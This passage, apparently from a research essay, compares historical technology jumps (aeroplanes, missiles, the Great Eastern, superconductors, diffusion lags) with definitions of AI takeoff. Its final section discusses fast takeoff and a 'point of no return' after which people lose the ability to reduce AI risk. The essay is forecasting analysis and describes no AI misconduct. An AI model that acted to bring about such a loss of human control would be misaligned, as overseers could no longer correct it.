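Some people did expect an Atlantic crossing. In April 1913, when the longest flight was still only 628 miles, the Daily Mail, a British newspaper, offered £10,000 for the first one. The American businessman Rodman Wanamaker ordered two flying boats to compete for the prize. The war stopped the contest, but several teams were ready to try soon after the war ended. In May 1919, one crew came down in the sea when the engine of their aeroplane, the Sopwith Atlantic, overheated. An American aeroplane crossed in stages the same month. It took more than ten days, though its longest hop covered over half the ocean in about 15 hours.

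The war therefore made the forecast date wrong by two to four years and probably made the jump larger. Aeroplanes kept getting faster while nobody was trying to fly the Atlantic, so when the contest resumed, the winner flew nearly twice as fast as Ingold.

### The missile of 1957

The 500-year jump that the Soviet R-7 missile produced in 1957 was easier to forecast in one respect, because a ballistic missile can't cross an ocean slowly, as an aeroplane with large enough fuel tanks can.

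Ignoring air resistance and the curve of the Earth, a missile launched at the best angle, 45 degrees, travels a distance of

R = v² / g

where v is its speed when the engine stops and g is the acceleration due to gravity. For 1,600 miles, v is about 9,800 knots. At 45 degrees, the speed over the ground is v divided by the square root of 2, or about 6,900 knots, which agrees with Grace's figure of 7,000.

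Germany's V-2 rocket of 1944 had a range of about 200 miles. By the same formula, it moved over the ground at about 2,400 knots, more than eight times the speed of the Constellation that set the Atlantic record the following year. Rockets were already much faster than aeroplanes, as aeroplanes had been faster than liners in 1914, but their range was far too short to cross an ocean. Because range grows with the square of speed, a rocket needed only about 2.8 times the speed to go eight times as far. An engineer in 1945 could have worked out that the first missile to cross the Atlantic would travel at around 7,000 knots, about 24 times as fast as the Constellation.

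Nobody seems to know exactly how fast the R-7 was. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in long-range military payload delivery* assumes about 10,000 knots and estimates that the first intercontinental missiles averaged at least 5,000. The uncertainty matters little, because the jump would be less than a hundred years only if the missile's ground speed were under 2,314 knots, and at that speed it would have come down within 300 kilometres.

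The formula gives the speed of the first crossing but not its date. Grace also points out that the jump was not inevitable. If rockets had improved no faster than aeroplanes, aeroplanes might have been flying at missile speeds by the time a rocket could cross the ocean, and the record would have shown no discontinuity.

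## Large jumps in performance with little value: the Great Eastern and high-temperature superconductors

In January 1858 the British engineer Isambard Kingdom Brunel launched the Great Eastern, a steamship about five times as heavy as any earlier ship. It ruined several of the companies that owned it. In 1987 physicists found a material that conducts electricity without resistance at 93 kelvin (degrees above absolute zero), up from a record of 35 a year earlier. Almost forty years later, most hospital MRI scanners still use an older superconductor that works only below about 10 kelvin.

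### Why the Great Eastern lost money

Early steamships had to carry so much coal on long voyages that they had little room for anything else. As Royal Museums Greenwich's *Great Eastern* explains, Brunel thought an enormous ship would solve this problem. The space inside a ship grows with the cube of its length, but water resistance grows roughly with the square, so a ship twice as long, with the same proportions, can carry eight times as much and needs only about four times the power to go at the same speed. The Great Eastern was 692 feet long and could take 4,000 passengers to Australia without refuelling.

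The Great Eastern could only earn back its cost if it sailed nearly full. The expense of building and launching the ship ruined its first company before it was finished. The next owners put it on the Atlantic route instead of the one it was built for, and only 35 people paid for its first crossing to New York, in June 1860. Even on its best Atlantic crossing it was only a little over half full, according to Shipping Today & Yesterday's *A dream too far*. The first American visit brought in $120,000 instead of the expected $700,000. After running costs, the company had $48,000 left, less than ten days' interest on its debts.

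Harbours and repair yards were also too small. In August 1862, soon after the ship first made good profits, a rock near New York tore a hole 83 feet long in its outer hull. No dry dock could hold the ship, so metalworkers had to repair it in the water, which took months and cost $350,000. New Histories (2010) blames that repair for ruining another company. In 1864 four of the company's directors bought the ship at auction for $125,000, a small fraction of what it had cost to build. They hired it out to lay telegraph cables, including the lasting Atlantic cable of 1866.

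Shipbreakers later bought the Great Eastern for £16,000 and sold the parts for £58,000. Lebiedowski (2005), in *The Technological Origins of the Modern Ocean Liners*, repeats a contemporary magazine's view that this was the only profit any owner made. This is probably too harsh, since the owners had asked for $250,000 in telegraph shares if the cable-laying succeeded.

### Whether it would have paid on the Australian route

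Many historians have called the Great Eastern a ship ahead of its time, but Lebiedowski considers it an engineering success and blames its failure on bad management and service in the wrong ocean. Brunel had designed it for warm seas, so it had no heating, and it sometimes rolled as much as 48 degrees in Atlantic storms. It never sailed to Australia as a passenger ship.

The history of other steamships suggests that the Great Eastern would have struggled on the Australian route too. *Migration to Australia, the Transition from Sail to Steam* (Hatton, 2025) dates the change to steam on emigrant voyages to Australia to the early 1880s, almost two decades later than on the Atlantic. Between 1852 and 1875, 24 shipping lines planned or started steam services to Australia, and 17 of them lasted less than five years. Coal was expensive east of the Cape of Good Hope. Far fewer people travelled back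 to Europe than travelled to Australia, and return cargoes were scarce outside the wool season.

The Great Eastern could have carried its own coal, but it would still have needed passengers and return cargo. Almost a million people went from Britain to Australia and New Zealand in the three decades from 1853, or about 33,000 a year. To fill the ship for three outward voyages a year, its owners would have needed more than a third of each year's emigrants. More than half of the emigrants travelled on subsidised passages, which British officials for years arranged mainly on sailing ships.

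The one lasting success on the route was the Great Britain, an earlier and much smaller ship by Brunel. It made 32 voyages to Australia, carrying about 500 passengers on average. Its owners had bought it for a fraction of its original cost and gradually turned it into a sailing ship with an auxiliary engine. Hatton also attributes its success to their shrewd management and some luck. Lebiedowski is therefore right that the Atlantic was a poor choice, but the Great Eastern seems to have been ahead of its market, though not of the engineering of its time.

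### A jump of 400 years, or 11, or none

AI Impacts' *Historic trends in ship size* (2019) had no long data series for civilian ships, so it compared the Great Eastern with the Royal Navy's largest warships. This substitute is reasonable, because three years before the Great Eastern, the world's largest ship was only about 4% larger than the Navy's largest. The Great Eastern was 416 years ahead of an exponential trend in tonnage, an old measure of cargo capacity based on length and width, and 407 years ahead in displacement, the weight of water a ship pushes aside.

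The largest warship in 1852 measured 3,759 tons, and the Great Eastern measured 22,990, about 6.1 times as much. A jump of 416 years implies that warships had been growing by only about 0.43% a year. But they had grown faster in the decades just before 1852, so a trend measured over a shorter period gives a smaller jump.

| Earlier trend | Size of the jump in years |
|---|---|
| AI Impacts' exponential trend | 416 |
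| Exponential, warships of 1804–52 | about 210 |
| Exponential, warships of 1839–52 | about 120 |
| AI Impacts' hyperbolic trend | 11 |
| Exponential, Brunel's two earlier steamships | almost none |

The hyperbola fits the warships well because their percentage growth was itself speeding up. AI Impacts found that one divided by the cube of tonnage fell in a nearly straight line, which would reach zero in about 1869:

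1 / tonnage³ = k × (1869 − year)

Here k is a constant. The expected tonnage doubles whenever the time left before 1869 shrinks to an eighth. In 1852 there were 17 years left. A ship 6.1 times as large was expected when that time had shrunk by a factor of 6.1³, or about 229, to less than a month. The Great Eastern was therefore about 11 years early. Measured by displacement, it was 13 years early.

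The formula predicts ships of any size by 1869, so no ship launched in 1858 could have been more than about 11 years early, even one a thousand times larger than the Great Eastern. The figure of 11 years therefore doesn't mean that the Great Eastern was only slightly unusual.

The hyperbola was also a bad forecast. No ship exceeded the Great Eastern in length until 1899 or in gross tonnage, a measure of internal volume, until 1901. Nuño Sempere's *Discontinuous Progress* counts the ship's length as a jump of about 40 years, which is close to the time other ships took to catch up. Measuring the jump by that delay doesn't require choosing an earlier trend, but nobody could have done it in 1858.

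The last row of the table uses gross tonnages from The Great Ocean Liners' *The Evolution of Size*. Brunel's Great Western of 1838 was 1,340 tons, and his Great Britain of 1845 was 3,270. If his ships had kept growing at the same percentage rate, they would have reached the Great Eastern's 18,915 tons in about 1859. Two ships are very little evidence of a trend, but they show that the Great Eastern was much less surprising to someone following Brunel's ships than to someone following the Navy's.

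The Great Eastern's size was probably an outlier, since every exponential trend drawn from the warships gives a jump of more than a century. The exact size of the jump is much less certain.

### The superconductors of 1986 and 1987

An ordinary wire resists the flow of electricity and wastes some of the energy as heat. In some materials, the resistance drops to exactly zero below a temperature called the critical temperature. The Dutch physicist Heike Kamerlingh Onnes discovered this in 1911 in mercury, which has a critical temperature of 4.2 kelvin. Over the next 75 years, researchers found materials with gradually higher critical temperatures, but none reached 30 kelvin. Physicists thought the leading theory, published in 1957, ruled out anything much higher.

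In 1986 researchers found superconductivity at 35 kelvin in a ceramic made of lanthanum, barium, copper and oxygen. Grace points out that this was mostly a theoretical surprise, because the material was an oxide instead of a metal alloy and the temperature was not far above the trend. The larger jump came the next year with a related ceramic, YBCO, which contains yttrium in place of lanthanum and superconducts at up to 93 kelvin.

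AI Impacts' *Historic trends in the maximum superconducting temperature* counts the first discovery as a jump of 26 years and YBCO as a jump of 140. By 1986 the record had risen by an average of 0.41 kelvin a year since 1911, so for YBCO:

(93 − 35) / 0.41 − 1 ≈ 140 years

This result also depends on the shape of the trend. If critical temperatures had been rising by a constant percentage, YBCO would have been only about 34 years ahead. The straight line is the better choice here because it puts the 1941 record at 16.5 kelvin, close to the true figure of 16, while steady percentage growth puts it below 10.

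AI Impacts also reports that progress sped up from 0.41 to 5.7 kelvin a year. The second figure seems to include hydrogen sulphide, which superconducts at about 200 kelvin but only under very high pressure. At ordinary pressure, the record rose to 133 kelvin by 1993 and then did not change for decades. Researchers in Texas have now reached 151 kelvin, according to Sabine's Newsletter. The discovery of these ceramics led to seven years of very rapid progress, then three decades in which the record rose little faster than it had before 1986.

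### From a warm ceramic to a useful wire

The 1987 record mattered because nitrogen is liquid at 77 kelvin. Engineers could cool YBCO with liquid nitrogen, which is cheap because nitrogen makes up most of the air, while the older superconductors usually needed liquid helium, at about 4 kelvin. Refrigeration also takes less energy at the higher temperature. The least work needed to remove one joule of heat is:

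(room temperature − cold temperature) / cold temperature

In a room at 300 kelvin, an ideal refrigerator needs 2.9 joules of work to remove one joule of heat at 77 kelvin, and about 70 joules at 4.2 kelvin. Real refrigerators need more at both temperatures, but the advantage of working at 77 kelvin is still large.

Cooling was only part of the problem, because magnets and cables need long wires that carry large currents. Manufacturers can draw niobium-titanium, the alloy in most MRI magnets, into thin, flexible wire, but YBCO is a brittle ceramic that cracks when bent.

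It also consists of many small crystals, or grains. Current flows easily within a grain, but much less can cross the boundary between two grains that point in different directions. The loss is severe when they are misaligned by more than a few degrees. In a long wire the current must cross many of these boundaries, and one bad stretch limits the current through the whole wire. A laboratory sample can therefore have a high critical temperature even if the material is useless as a wire.

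Manufacturers solved both problems by making tape. They coat a thin metal strip with layers that force the crystals to line up, then deposit a film of YBCO or a similar compound on top. The film is about a thousandth of a millimetre thick, so it can bend with the strip. But the process is slow and exacting, and most of the finished tape is metal that carries no supercurrent.

Buyers usually compare superconducting wire by its price per metre for each thousand amperes it can carry. A tape that costs $30 a metre and carries 300 amperes, for example, works out at $100 per thousand amperes. If a better film lets the tape carry 600 amperes at the same price per metre, that figure falls to $50, even though the critical temperature has not changed.

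Several companies now sell such tape by the kilometre, but its uses have grown slowly. A superconducting power cable about one kilometre long, made with an older bismuth-based ceramic tape, began operating in Essen, Germany, in 2014, and Shanghai connected a slightly longer cable in 2021. These cables can carry a lot of power through narrow ducts, which is most valuable in crowded cities where digging is expensive. Elsewhere, that advantage matters less, and ordinary copper and aluminium cables need no cooling.

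Fusion research has become a major new use for high-temperature superconductors. A fusion reactor of the common doughnut-shaped design holds hot gas in place with magnets, and stronger magnets allow a smaller reactor. In 2021 the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the company Commonwealth Fusion Systems tested a large magnet containing more than 200 kilometres of superconducting tape. It reached 20 tesla, well beyond the practical range of niobium-titanium. The test came 34 years after the discovery of YBCO, and its success doesn't show that a fusion power station would be profitable.

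That magnet ran at about 20 kelvin, far below the temperature of liquid nitrogen. Its designers chose the tape because it carries large currents in very strong magnetic fields at that temperature. The most promising use of the material therefore doesn't rely on its ability to superconduct in liquid nitrogen, which made it famous.

Critical temperature still matters. Centro de Física de Materiales' *What is the maximum critical temperature of conventional superconductors at ambient pressure?*, about a 2025 study, calls raising the critical temperature essential for real-world applications. A higher critical temperature makes cooling cheaper or leaves a wider safety margin at the same operating temperature. But it does not make a material flexible, align its crystals or lower the price of tape, which were the harder problems after 1987.

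### Records in a quality that was not the bottleneck

A technology needs several qualities, and a large gain in one adds little value while another is still lacking. The Great Eastern had far more room than its owners could fill. YBCO stayed superconducting at higher temperatures than earlier materials, but nobody could yet make a good long wire from it. Better docks and more passengers would have added more value than a still larger ship, and better wire would have added more than a still higher superconducting temperature.

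Korzekwa's point about designers who neglect every quality but one applies here too. Grace found that the 16 metrics for product features averaged 4.6 discontinuities each, while the other 22 averaged 0.7. She had picked trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so these averages are too high for technology in general, but the difference between the two groups fits the Great Eastern, whose size was a product feature. A determined engineer with enough money from investors could build a giant ship without knowing how to fill it. The superconductor record is a technical measurement rather than a product feature, and it jumped because researchers had found a new class of materials.

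The number of paying passengers per voyage would have been a better guide to when the Great Eastern became valuable, and the price of carrying a thousand amperes over a metre would have been a better guide for high-temperature superconductors. The Great Eastern, then the largest ship in the world, carried 35 paying passengers on its first passenger voyage.

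## What the cases share and where they differ

The table compares the seven cases, with separate rows for bombs and reactors because fission led to both. Every first demonstration is abrupt, so the first-demonstration column shows whether specialists expected it.

| Technology | First demonstration | Performance jump | Value arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid corn | Disputed: crosses of inbred lines, 1908 | Small: yields 9 to 16% above older corn in Iowa tests | Fast in the best areas: 10–90 times of 4 to 13 years by state (share of corn land) |
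| Electric motors | Expected: motors driving factory machines, 1883 | None established | Slow: 10–90 time of over 35 years (share of factory power) |
| Atomic bombs | Disputed: Trinity test, 1945 | Large: about 7,000 years (energy per kilogram) | Fast: under a month (damage per aircraft) or about four years (a dependable arsenal) |
| Nuclear reactors | Expected: Chicago Pile-1, 1942 | None established | Slow: 40 years from the first large station to the peak (share of electricity) |
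| Atlantic telegraph | Disputed: cable of 1858 | Large: 2,085 years in 1858 and 1,335 in 1866 (speed of a short message) | Fast: within a year of the 1866 cable (cotton prices) |
| Aeroplanes | Disputed: Wright Flyer, 1903 | Large over the Atlantic: 351 years in 1919. Moderate in airspeed: 19 years in 1956 | Fast for armies: 1914–18 (aircraft built). Slow for airlines: 1939 to about 1958 (share of Atlantic passengers) |
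| Great Eastern | Expected: first passenger voyage, 1860 | Large on most trends: 416 years, or 11 on a hyperbola (tonnage) | None as a passenger ship (profit) |
| High-temperature superconductors | Surprising: a ceramic at 35 kelvin, 1986 | Large: 140 years in 1987 (critical temperature) | Slow: still limited after almost 40 years (use in cables and magnets) |

"Disputed" covers a wide range of doubt. Korzekwa reports, for example, that the scientists' estimates of the bomb's power varied widely before Trinity, and that some of the scientists expected it to fail entirely.

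Value did not always follow soon after a large jump in performance. It did for the bomb and the 1866 cable, but not for the Great Eastern or high-temperature superconductors. Value could also come without a large jump before it. Armies were buying aeroplanes by the thousand before the jump of 1919, and hybrid corn spread through Iowa in about four years with only a small jump in yield.

### Why value came quickly or slowly

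Value came soonest where the performance jump was in the quality that most limited buyers. For an air force this was explosive power per kilogram, and for cotton merchants it was the speed of news. Factory owners in the 1890s already had enough power but needed a better layout, which a motor alone did not provide.

The 1866 cable also needed very little complementary investment, because telegraph networks already covered Britain and the eastern United States. Grace estimates that messages were passing less than a day after the ship brought the cable into port. Businesses began paying five to ten dollars a word to use the cable, according to American Heritage's *Words Under Water*. By contrast, motors needed new buildings and machine tools, and the Great Eastern needed docks that did not exist.

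Nearly all of Iowa's about 200,000 farms switched to hybrid corn within a few years, even though each farmer had to decide separately. A farmer could plant a few acres, look at the crop and go back to the old seed the next spring, without waiting for anyone else. Far fewer people had to decide about factory motors, but each decision committed them to equipment that would last for decades.

Limited production capacity delayed the bomb arsenal and superconducting tape. Seed companies could expand more easily, since ordinary farmland could grow their product.

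Governments at war bought bombs and aeroplanes at prices that few other customers would have paid. This shortened the lag much more for military uses than for airlines and power companies.

With five possible causes, at least one will fit almost any outcome after the fact, so it helps to check these explanations against other technologies. Stokey (2021), in *Technology diffusion*, reviews several studies that make this possible.

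Edwin Mansfield studied twelve innovations in coal mining, steel, brewing and railways. On average, an innovation took 7.8 years to reach half of the large firms in its industry, with a range of 0.9 to 15 years. Innovations spread faster when they were more profitable and more slowly when they cost more relative to a firm's assets. Mansfield measured profitability by dividing the payback time that firms normally required by the innovation's payback time. In his equation, raising that ratio by one adds 0.53 to the slope b of the logistic curve. A slope of 0.5 would become 1.03, and the time from 10% to 90% adoption would fall from 8.8 years to 4.3.

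Mansfield's findings support the idea that innovations spread quickly when they are cheap and profitable to adopt. They give less support to the argument that durable old equipment slowed electrification, because he found only a statistically insignificant effect of that kind. His evidence is limited, though, because his equation has six estimated parameters for only twelve innovations, so its very close fit is not surprising.

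The slow adoption of tractors seems to have had a cause outside the technology. Their quality-adjusted price fell most sharply before 1920, but few American farmers bought one in those years. Stokey reports that Rodolfo Manuelli and Ananth Seshadri attribute much of the later spread to farm wages, which rose steeply from the mid-1930s and made saving labour more worthwhile. Someone who tracked only the tractor's price and quality would have expected its economic value to come earlier than it did.

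Diesel locomotives spread slowly at first and then quickly. American railways began using them in 1925, but diesels made up only about 10% of locomotives in 1945, before rising to almost 90% by 1955. Stokey finds the slow start puzzling because diesels were more efficient from the beginning. She suggests that the Depression and the war may have discouraged railways from making such a large investment.

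### Jumps across 38 trends

AI Impacts examined 38 trends in 21 areas of technology. Twenty trends had at least one jump of ten years or more, and 12 had a jump that was both large and robust. Ten events produced all of these large, robust jumps.

Six of the ten large jumps come from the cases in the table: the Great Eastern, the cables of 1858 and 1866, the Atlantic flight of 1919, the atomic bomb and the superconductor YBCO. The other four are the Pyramid of Djoser, the George Washington Bridge, the Paris Gun and the R-7 missile. The table therefore contains far more large jumps than a random set of technologies would.

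AI Impacts looked for trends likely to contain jumps and therefore treats its totals as a loose upper bound. Even so, large robust jumps made up only 14% of the progress in an average trend.

The results differ greatly by type of metric:

| Type of metric | Trends | With a jump of 10 years or more | With a jump of 100 years or more | Average number of jumps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product features, such as ship size | 16 | 13 | 11 | 4.6 |
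| Technical features, such as light intensity | 8 | 4 | 3 | 1.0 |
| Product performance, such as cotton ginned per person per day | 6 | 2 | 0 | 0.3 |
| All other types, including value | 8 | 1 | 1 | 0.6 |

The high average for product features depends heavily on ships and tall structures. Two measures of ship size contributed 17 jumps and four measures of height at least 20, together half of the 73 jumps in that row. One event can also count several times. Columbus's second voyage, in 1493, counted as three jumps of 1,465 years, in the speed of carrying passengers, messages and military payloads across the Atlantic, although the same ships would have carried all three.

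At most eight of the 38 trends measured value, and probably fewer, because the last row also includes other types of trend. Only one trend in that row had jumps. Its five jumps, four of them large, match AI Impacts' results for the total number of books produced. The direct measures of value, such as the price of books and the cost of explosives, therefore seem to have had no jumps.

The totals are weak evidence that value arrives gradually, because a sudden gain can be missing from them if records are poor. The price of books fell steeply after the invention of printing, but AI Impacts could not tell whether the fall was a discontinuity because the earlier price trend was unclear.

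### Sempere's attempt at a base rate

Estimating how often technologies jump requires a sample that nobody chose for its jumps. Nuño Sempere, who had measured the Great Eastern's length in *Discontinuous Progress*, tried to assemble one by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list on the history of technology, whose editors were probably not thinking about sudden progress. After reading briefly about each, he judged that 19 had a discontinuity, 13 might have one and 18 probably did not.

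Sempere rated 12 of the discontinuities as big, which is 24% of the sample. AI Impacts had found large robust jumps in about a third of its trends, so he assumed that closer study would confirm a third of his 12. That would be four technologies, or 8% of the sample.

A researcher at AI Impacts questioned this adjustment. The group had also investigated eight of Sempere's technologies. He had rated seven of those eight as plausibly big, and AI Impacts had found large robust jumps in three of the seven. Applying that share to all 12 technologies he rated plausibly big would give about five in 50, or 10%. But seven cases are too few to show that three in seven is a better estimate than one in three.

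The same researcher pointed out that Sempere's entries ranged in breadth from robotics to condoms. A field as broad as robotics contains many technologies, so it is more likely to include a jump, and the rate for a single technology should be lower. Sempere compared the broad and narrow entries and found big jumps in 24% of each group, although the broad ones had more medium-sized jumps.

Another critic thought the distinction between continuous and discontinuous progress was nearly useless, because with enough archives and hindsight someone can find a smooth series of improvements behind almost anything. The critic preferred to ask whether the effects were sudden for the people who had to respond to them. Sempere replied that if hindsight makes progress look smoother, his count of 12 big discontinuities is a minimum.

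That reply leaves unclear which kind of suddenness he was counting. He included aviation because the Wrights made unusually rapid progress towards flight, but airspeed records show no discontinuity until 1956. His range of 8 to 24% is a useful rough estimate of how often a technology's history contains something that looks abrupt, but not of how often performance jumps or economic value arrives suddenly.

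### Poor first versions and fast improvement

Korzekwa's rule that first versions have little practical value fits most of the cases, but not the atomic bomb. Small electric motors are a partial exception, because workshops found them worth paying for within a few years. He does not apply his patterns to most ship-size records, which he thinks were usually set because someone had the means and desire to build a large ship.

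Part of this pattern comes from the definition of a first demonstration. If it means the first device that worked at all, that device will usually be a bad one. Starting from the 1866 cable instead of the 1858 one would make the first version look excellent.

Lost records can have the opposite effect, because historians may mistake the first good version of a technology for the first version if a useless earlier one has been forgotten. Records of early cotton gins have been lost, and they may have included several such useless machines. Korzekwa's pattern could therefore be more common than the surviving examples suggest, and nobody has counted how often it fails.

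He also claims that progress usually speeds up after the first version. The greatest intensity of artificial light doubled about every ten years from 1800 to 1945, but about every six months for more than 15 years after the first laser. The energy released per kilogram of conventional explosive rose by 20% in the century before 1945. By 1960, the best nuclear weapons released about a thousand times as much per kilogram as the first one. He attributes this to designers leaving many easy improvements undone in the first version and learning more once people are making and using it.

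Transatlantic telegraphy shows how uneven this improvement can be. The Queen's message of 1858 travelled at about six words an hour. Atlantic Cable's *Cable Signalling Speed and Traffic Capacity* gives six to eight words a minute for the 1866 cable, and 40 for long cables with automatic transmitters in 1898. Speed therefore doubled every 1.3 years on average between 1858 and 1866, and then about every 13 years until 1898. The early gain came in a single step, after eight years without a working cable, so users did not experience steady, rapid improvement.

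Two of the other cases fit the claim even less well, since the superconductor record stalled after 1993 and no ship surpassed the Great Eastern for decades. Korzekwa himself gives computer hardware as a counterexample, because its progress stayed smooth when the underlying technology changed. Famous technologies are also a biased sample, because inventions that started badly and stayed bad are rarely remembered. This makes fast improvement look more dependable than it is.

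He also observes that lesser-known advances often come shortly before a famous one. For instance, the telegraph and the aeroplane both first crossed the Atlantic during a period of about a century in which steamships cut the crossing time by three quarters. He suspects that the general acceleration of technology between 1700 and 2000 may explain the pattern. Hybrid corn doesn't fit it well, because American corn yields had been flat for decades before hybrids spread.

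### Whether lags have shortened

*An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2008) estimates how long 15 technologies took to reach 166 countries. Comin and Hobijn often lacked figures for the first years of use, so they inferred the arrival date from the shape of the later usage curve. In their model, use grows steeply soon after a technology arrives and then levels off, so a curve that is still steep implies a recent arrival. For steam and motor ships, this method gives arrival dates of 1813 for the United States, 1868 for Argentina, 1901 for Japan and 1959 for Nigeria.

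The average lag between invention and adoption was 47 years in this version of their study and 45 in the one published as Comin and Hobijn (2010). But in almost a third of the cases with enough data, their method dated a technology's arrival to more than ten years before its invention, and Comin and Hobijn left those estimates out. Some of the excluded estimates were for African countries that had gone through decolonisation or civil war, so the remaining sample leans towards countries with steadier histories and better records.

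Lags seem to have shortened. Comin and Hobijn found that technologies invented ten years later had an average lag 4.3 years shorter in reaching countries. The trend was almost the same before and after 1950, so it began long before digital technology. Fink and colleagues also found a long decline, with average lags of 51 years for the telegraph, 49 for electricity, 28 for passenger aviation and only 2 for 4G mobile networks.

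The most recent part of the decline is less convincing. All the post-1990 technologies in the data are generations of mobile networks, which operators could often add to existing sites. The data also end in 2023, so they cannot include a lag of more than 14 years for a technology from 2009.

The lag also depends on the starting date. Fink and colleagues give electric cars a lag of 37 years, counted from a General Motors prototype of 1973. Electric cars were on the road before 1900, and counting from then would make the lag more than a century. Solar power, which they date from a silicon cell of 1954, has an average lag of 56 years, longer than the telegraph's.

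Getting a technology earlier also does not mean that a country gets its full benefit sooner. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri, 2018) found that the gap in adoption lags between rich and poor countries narrowed over two centuries, while the gap in how intensively they used the technologies widened. Fink and colleagues found the same widening for technologies invented before 1990, but not for mobile networks. They estimate that developing economies use 4G about 35% more intensively than advanced ones. However, they measured this by how many people a network covers, which is weak evidence of what those people do with it.

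The average trend is a poor predictor of the lag for any single technology. In Fink and colleagues' data, the year of invention explains a little less than half of the variation in lags (measured on a logarithmic scale). The cases in the table do not follow the trend. For example, the telegraph cable of 1858 had a far shorter lag than the superconductors of 1986.

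## Which measure claims about AI takeoff refer to

Writers on the future of AI use "takeoff" to mean the transition from AI with limited influence on the world to AI with overwhelming influence. They disagree about whether it will be fast or slow, but they often measure different things. Some measure how quickly AI's capabilities improve, and others how quickly AI affects the economy. With factory motors, productivity rose about forty years after the first working device, so the choice of measure could matter a great deal for AI.

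### What each definition times

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines the speed of AI takeoff by how long AI takes to go from being about as capable as a human to far surpassing people at almost everything. AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) lists his ranges as decades or centuries for a slow takeoff, months or years for a moderate one, and minutes to days for a fast one. His definition is based on performance, so it does not depend on the AI's economic value.

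The AI researcher Paul Christiano defined takeoff speed by economic value in his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*. He calls takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year. At 3% a year, roughly the recent rate, it takes 23 years. Even a "slow" takeoff would therefore be an economic upheaval, which Christiano has compared to an Industrial Revolution 10 to 100 times as fast.

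In a report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, Tom Davidson asks how long it will take to go from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could readily automate all of them. He weights each task by its economic value in 2020. "Readily" means that organisations would profit from the necessary changes and could make them within a year if they prioritised them. There must also be enough computing power to replace everyone who now does the work.

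Davidson's percentage measures what AI could do, whether or not anyone uses it for that. The equivalent for hybrid corn would be the share of land where the new seed would be profitable, including land where farmers had not yet planted it. Davidson considered measuring how long economic growth takes to rise instead, for example from 5% to 30% a year, but decided against it because bottlenecks could hold back AI's effect on the economy even if AI improved explosively.

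In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish the invention of AI methods from the development of useful products and from the diffusion of those products. They expect diffusion to take decades even if invention is quick, so a sudden advance in a laboratory would not refute that prediction.

A fifth definition comes from the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, in *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds*. He cares most about the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI. He calls a takeoff slow to the extent that five conditions hold in the period before it:

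- Smaller failures have given people a chance to learn.
- The important AI systems differ from one another.
- Many people are alarmed about the risks.
- Several projects are close to the lead.
- The world is already changing quickly and strangely.

None of these conditions is a length of time, and some could hold without the others.

| Definition | What it tracks | Kind of measure |
|---|---|---|
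| Bostrom | Time from human-level AI to superintelligence | Performance |
| Christiano | Whether output doubles in four years before it doubles in one | Value |
| Davidson | Time from 20% to 100% of cognitive tasks | Performance, weighted by potential value |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | Invention, products and diffusion separately | First demonstration and value |
| Kokotajlo | Conditions before a point of no return | Effect on the world, but not on output |

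### How the starting point changes Davidson's answer

Davidson calculates how long takeoff lasts by dividing a distance by a speed. The distance is how much more "effective compute" it takes to train AI that can do all cognitive tasks than AI that can do 20% of them. Effective compute combines the amount of computation with the quality of the software, so software that learns the same thing with half the computation doubles effective compute. His best guess is a factor of 10,000, or four orders of magnitude, but he thinks anything from one to eight orders of magnitude is plausible.

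If people invested more but AI did not help with the research, he estimates that developers would cover about half a factor of ten a year:

4 / 0.5 = 8 years

Takeoff speeds up when AI starts to do AI research, and his full model gives a takeoff of five years with its best-guess inputs. The median falls to about three years when the model accounts for uncertainty in those inputs. The model leaves out delays in deploying AI, so these are estimates of when AI could do the work.

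The answer also depends on which tasks count. *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff* gives probabilities for two sets of tasks, assuming that AI able to do all cognitive tasks arrives by 2100.

| Takeoff takes less than | Tasks in the whole economy | Tasks in AI research |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 25% | 10% |
| 3 years | 50% | 30% |
| 10 years | 80% | 70% |

Davidson expects AI research to be easier to automate than most other work. By the time AI could do 20% of tasks in the economy, it would already be doing much of the research on better AI, and progress would be fast. The two columns describe the same expected future, but the measurement based on research tasks starts earlier, while progress is still slower.

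He thinks superintelligence would probably follow in less than a year, because AI able to do all cognitive work could multiply the effort going into software more than tenfold. On Bostrom's scale, that would be a moderate takeoff.

This forecast does not require a discontinuity. *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* compares it to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but very steep. Its author used to call this view "slow takeoff" but now accepts Davidson's objection that the name is misleading.

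### World output as a barometer

Christiano chose world output because he expects very powerful AI to make it grow much faster and thinks this growth is a good indicator of other large effects, including military advantages. A country that can produce far more can usually build more weapons. Output is also a single number that statisticians already estimate every year.

He argues that takeoff should be slow because a worse version of a technology is easier to build and so should come first, and a slightly worse version of very powerful AI should have almost as large an effect. We should therefore see growth of perhaps 50% a year before we see 100%, and he expects the gap to last years. He names nuclear weapons as the biggest exception to this pattern.

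The second step is weaker. The Atlantic cable of 1858 was a worse version of the 1866 cable, but it did almost nothing for trade. Christiano's answer to such cases is that large, cheap improvements are rare in industries where many people are already looking for them, and he expects companies to be spending enormous sums on AI by the time it is powerful. The history of the telegraph partly supports him, since lack of money caused much of the delay after 1858.

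AI Impacts checked whether world output has usually followed a pattern in which each doubling in n years comes after an earlier doubling in no more than 4n years. It found two exceptions. Output doubled in the 1,000 years from 4000 to 3000 BC, though it had never before doubled in as few as 4,000 years. It also seems to have doubled between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the beginning of farming, without having first doubled in 24,000 years or less. Every later doubling fits the pattern, including those of the Industrial Revolution.

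This is only weak evidence for a slow takeoff. Farming and industry are the two best-known cases in which a new way of producing things changed the growth of the world economy, and farming was an exception. The estimates for prehistory are also thousands of years apart, so any sharper change in between would not show up. The exceptions include a doubling that took 6,000 years, which the test counts as "fast", so the test does not measure speed in the usual sense.

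*A slow takeoff might still look fast* points out that a takeoff can also pass Christiano's test and still feel abrupt. Suppose AI can replace people at any work, so total output is human output plus AI output. In the table, human output starts at 100 and grows by 3% a year, while AI output starts at a little over 1 and triples every year.

| Year | Human output | AI output | Total | Growth in total |
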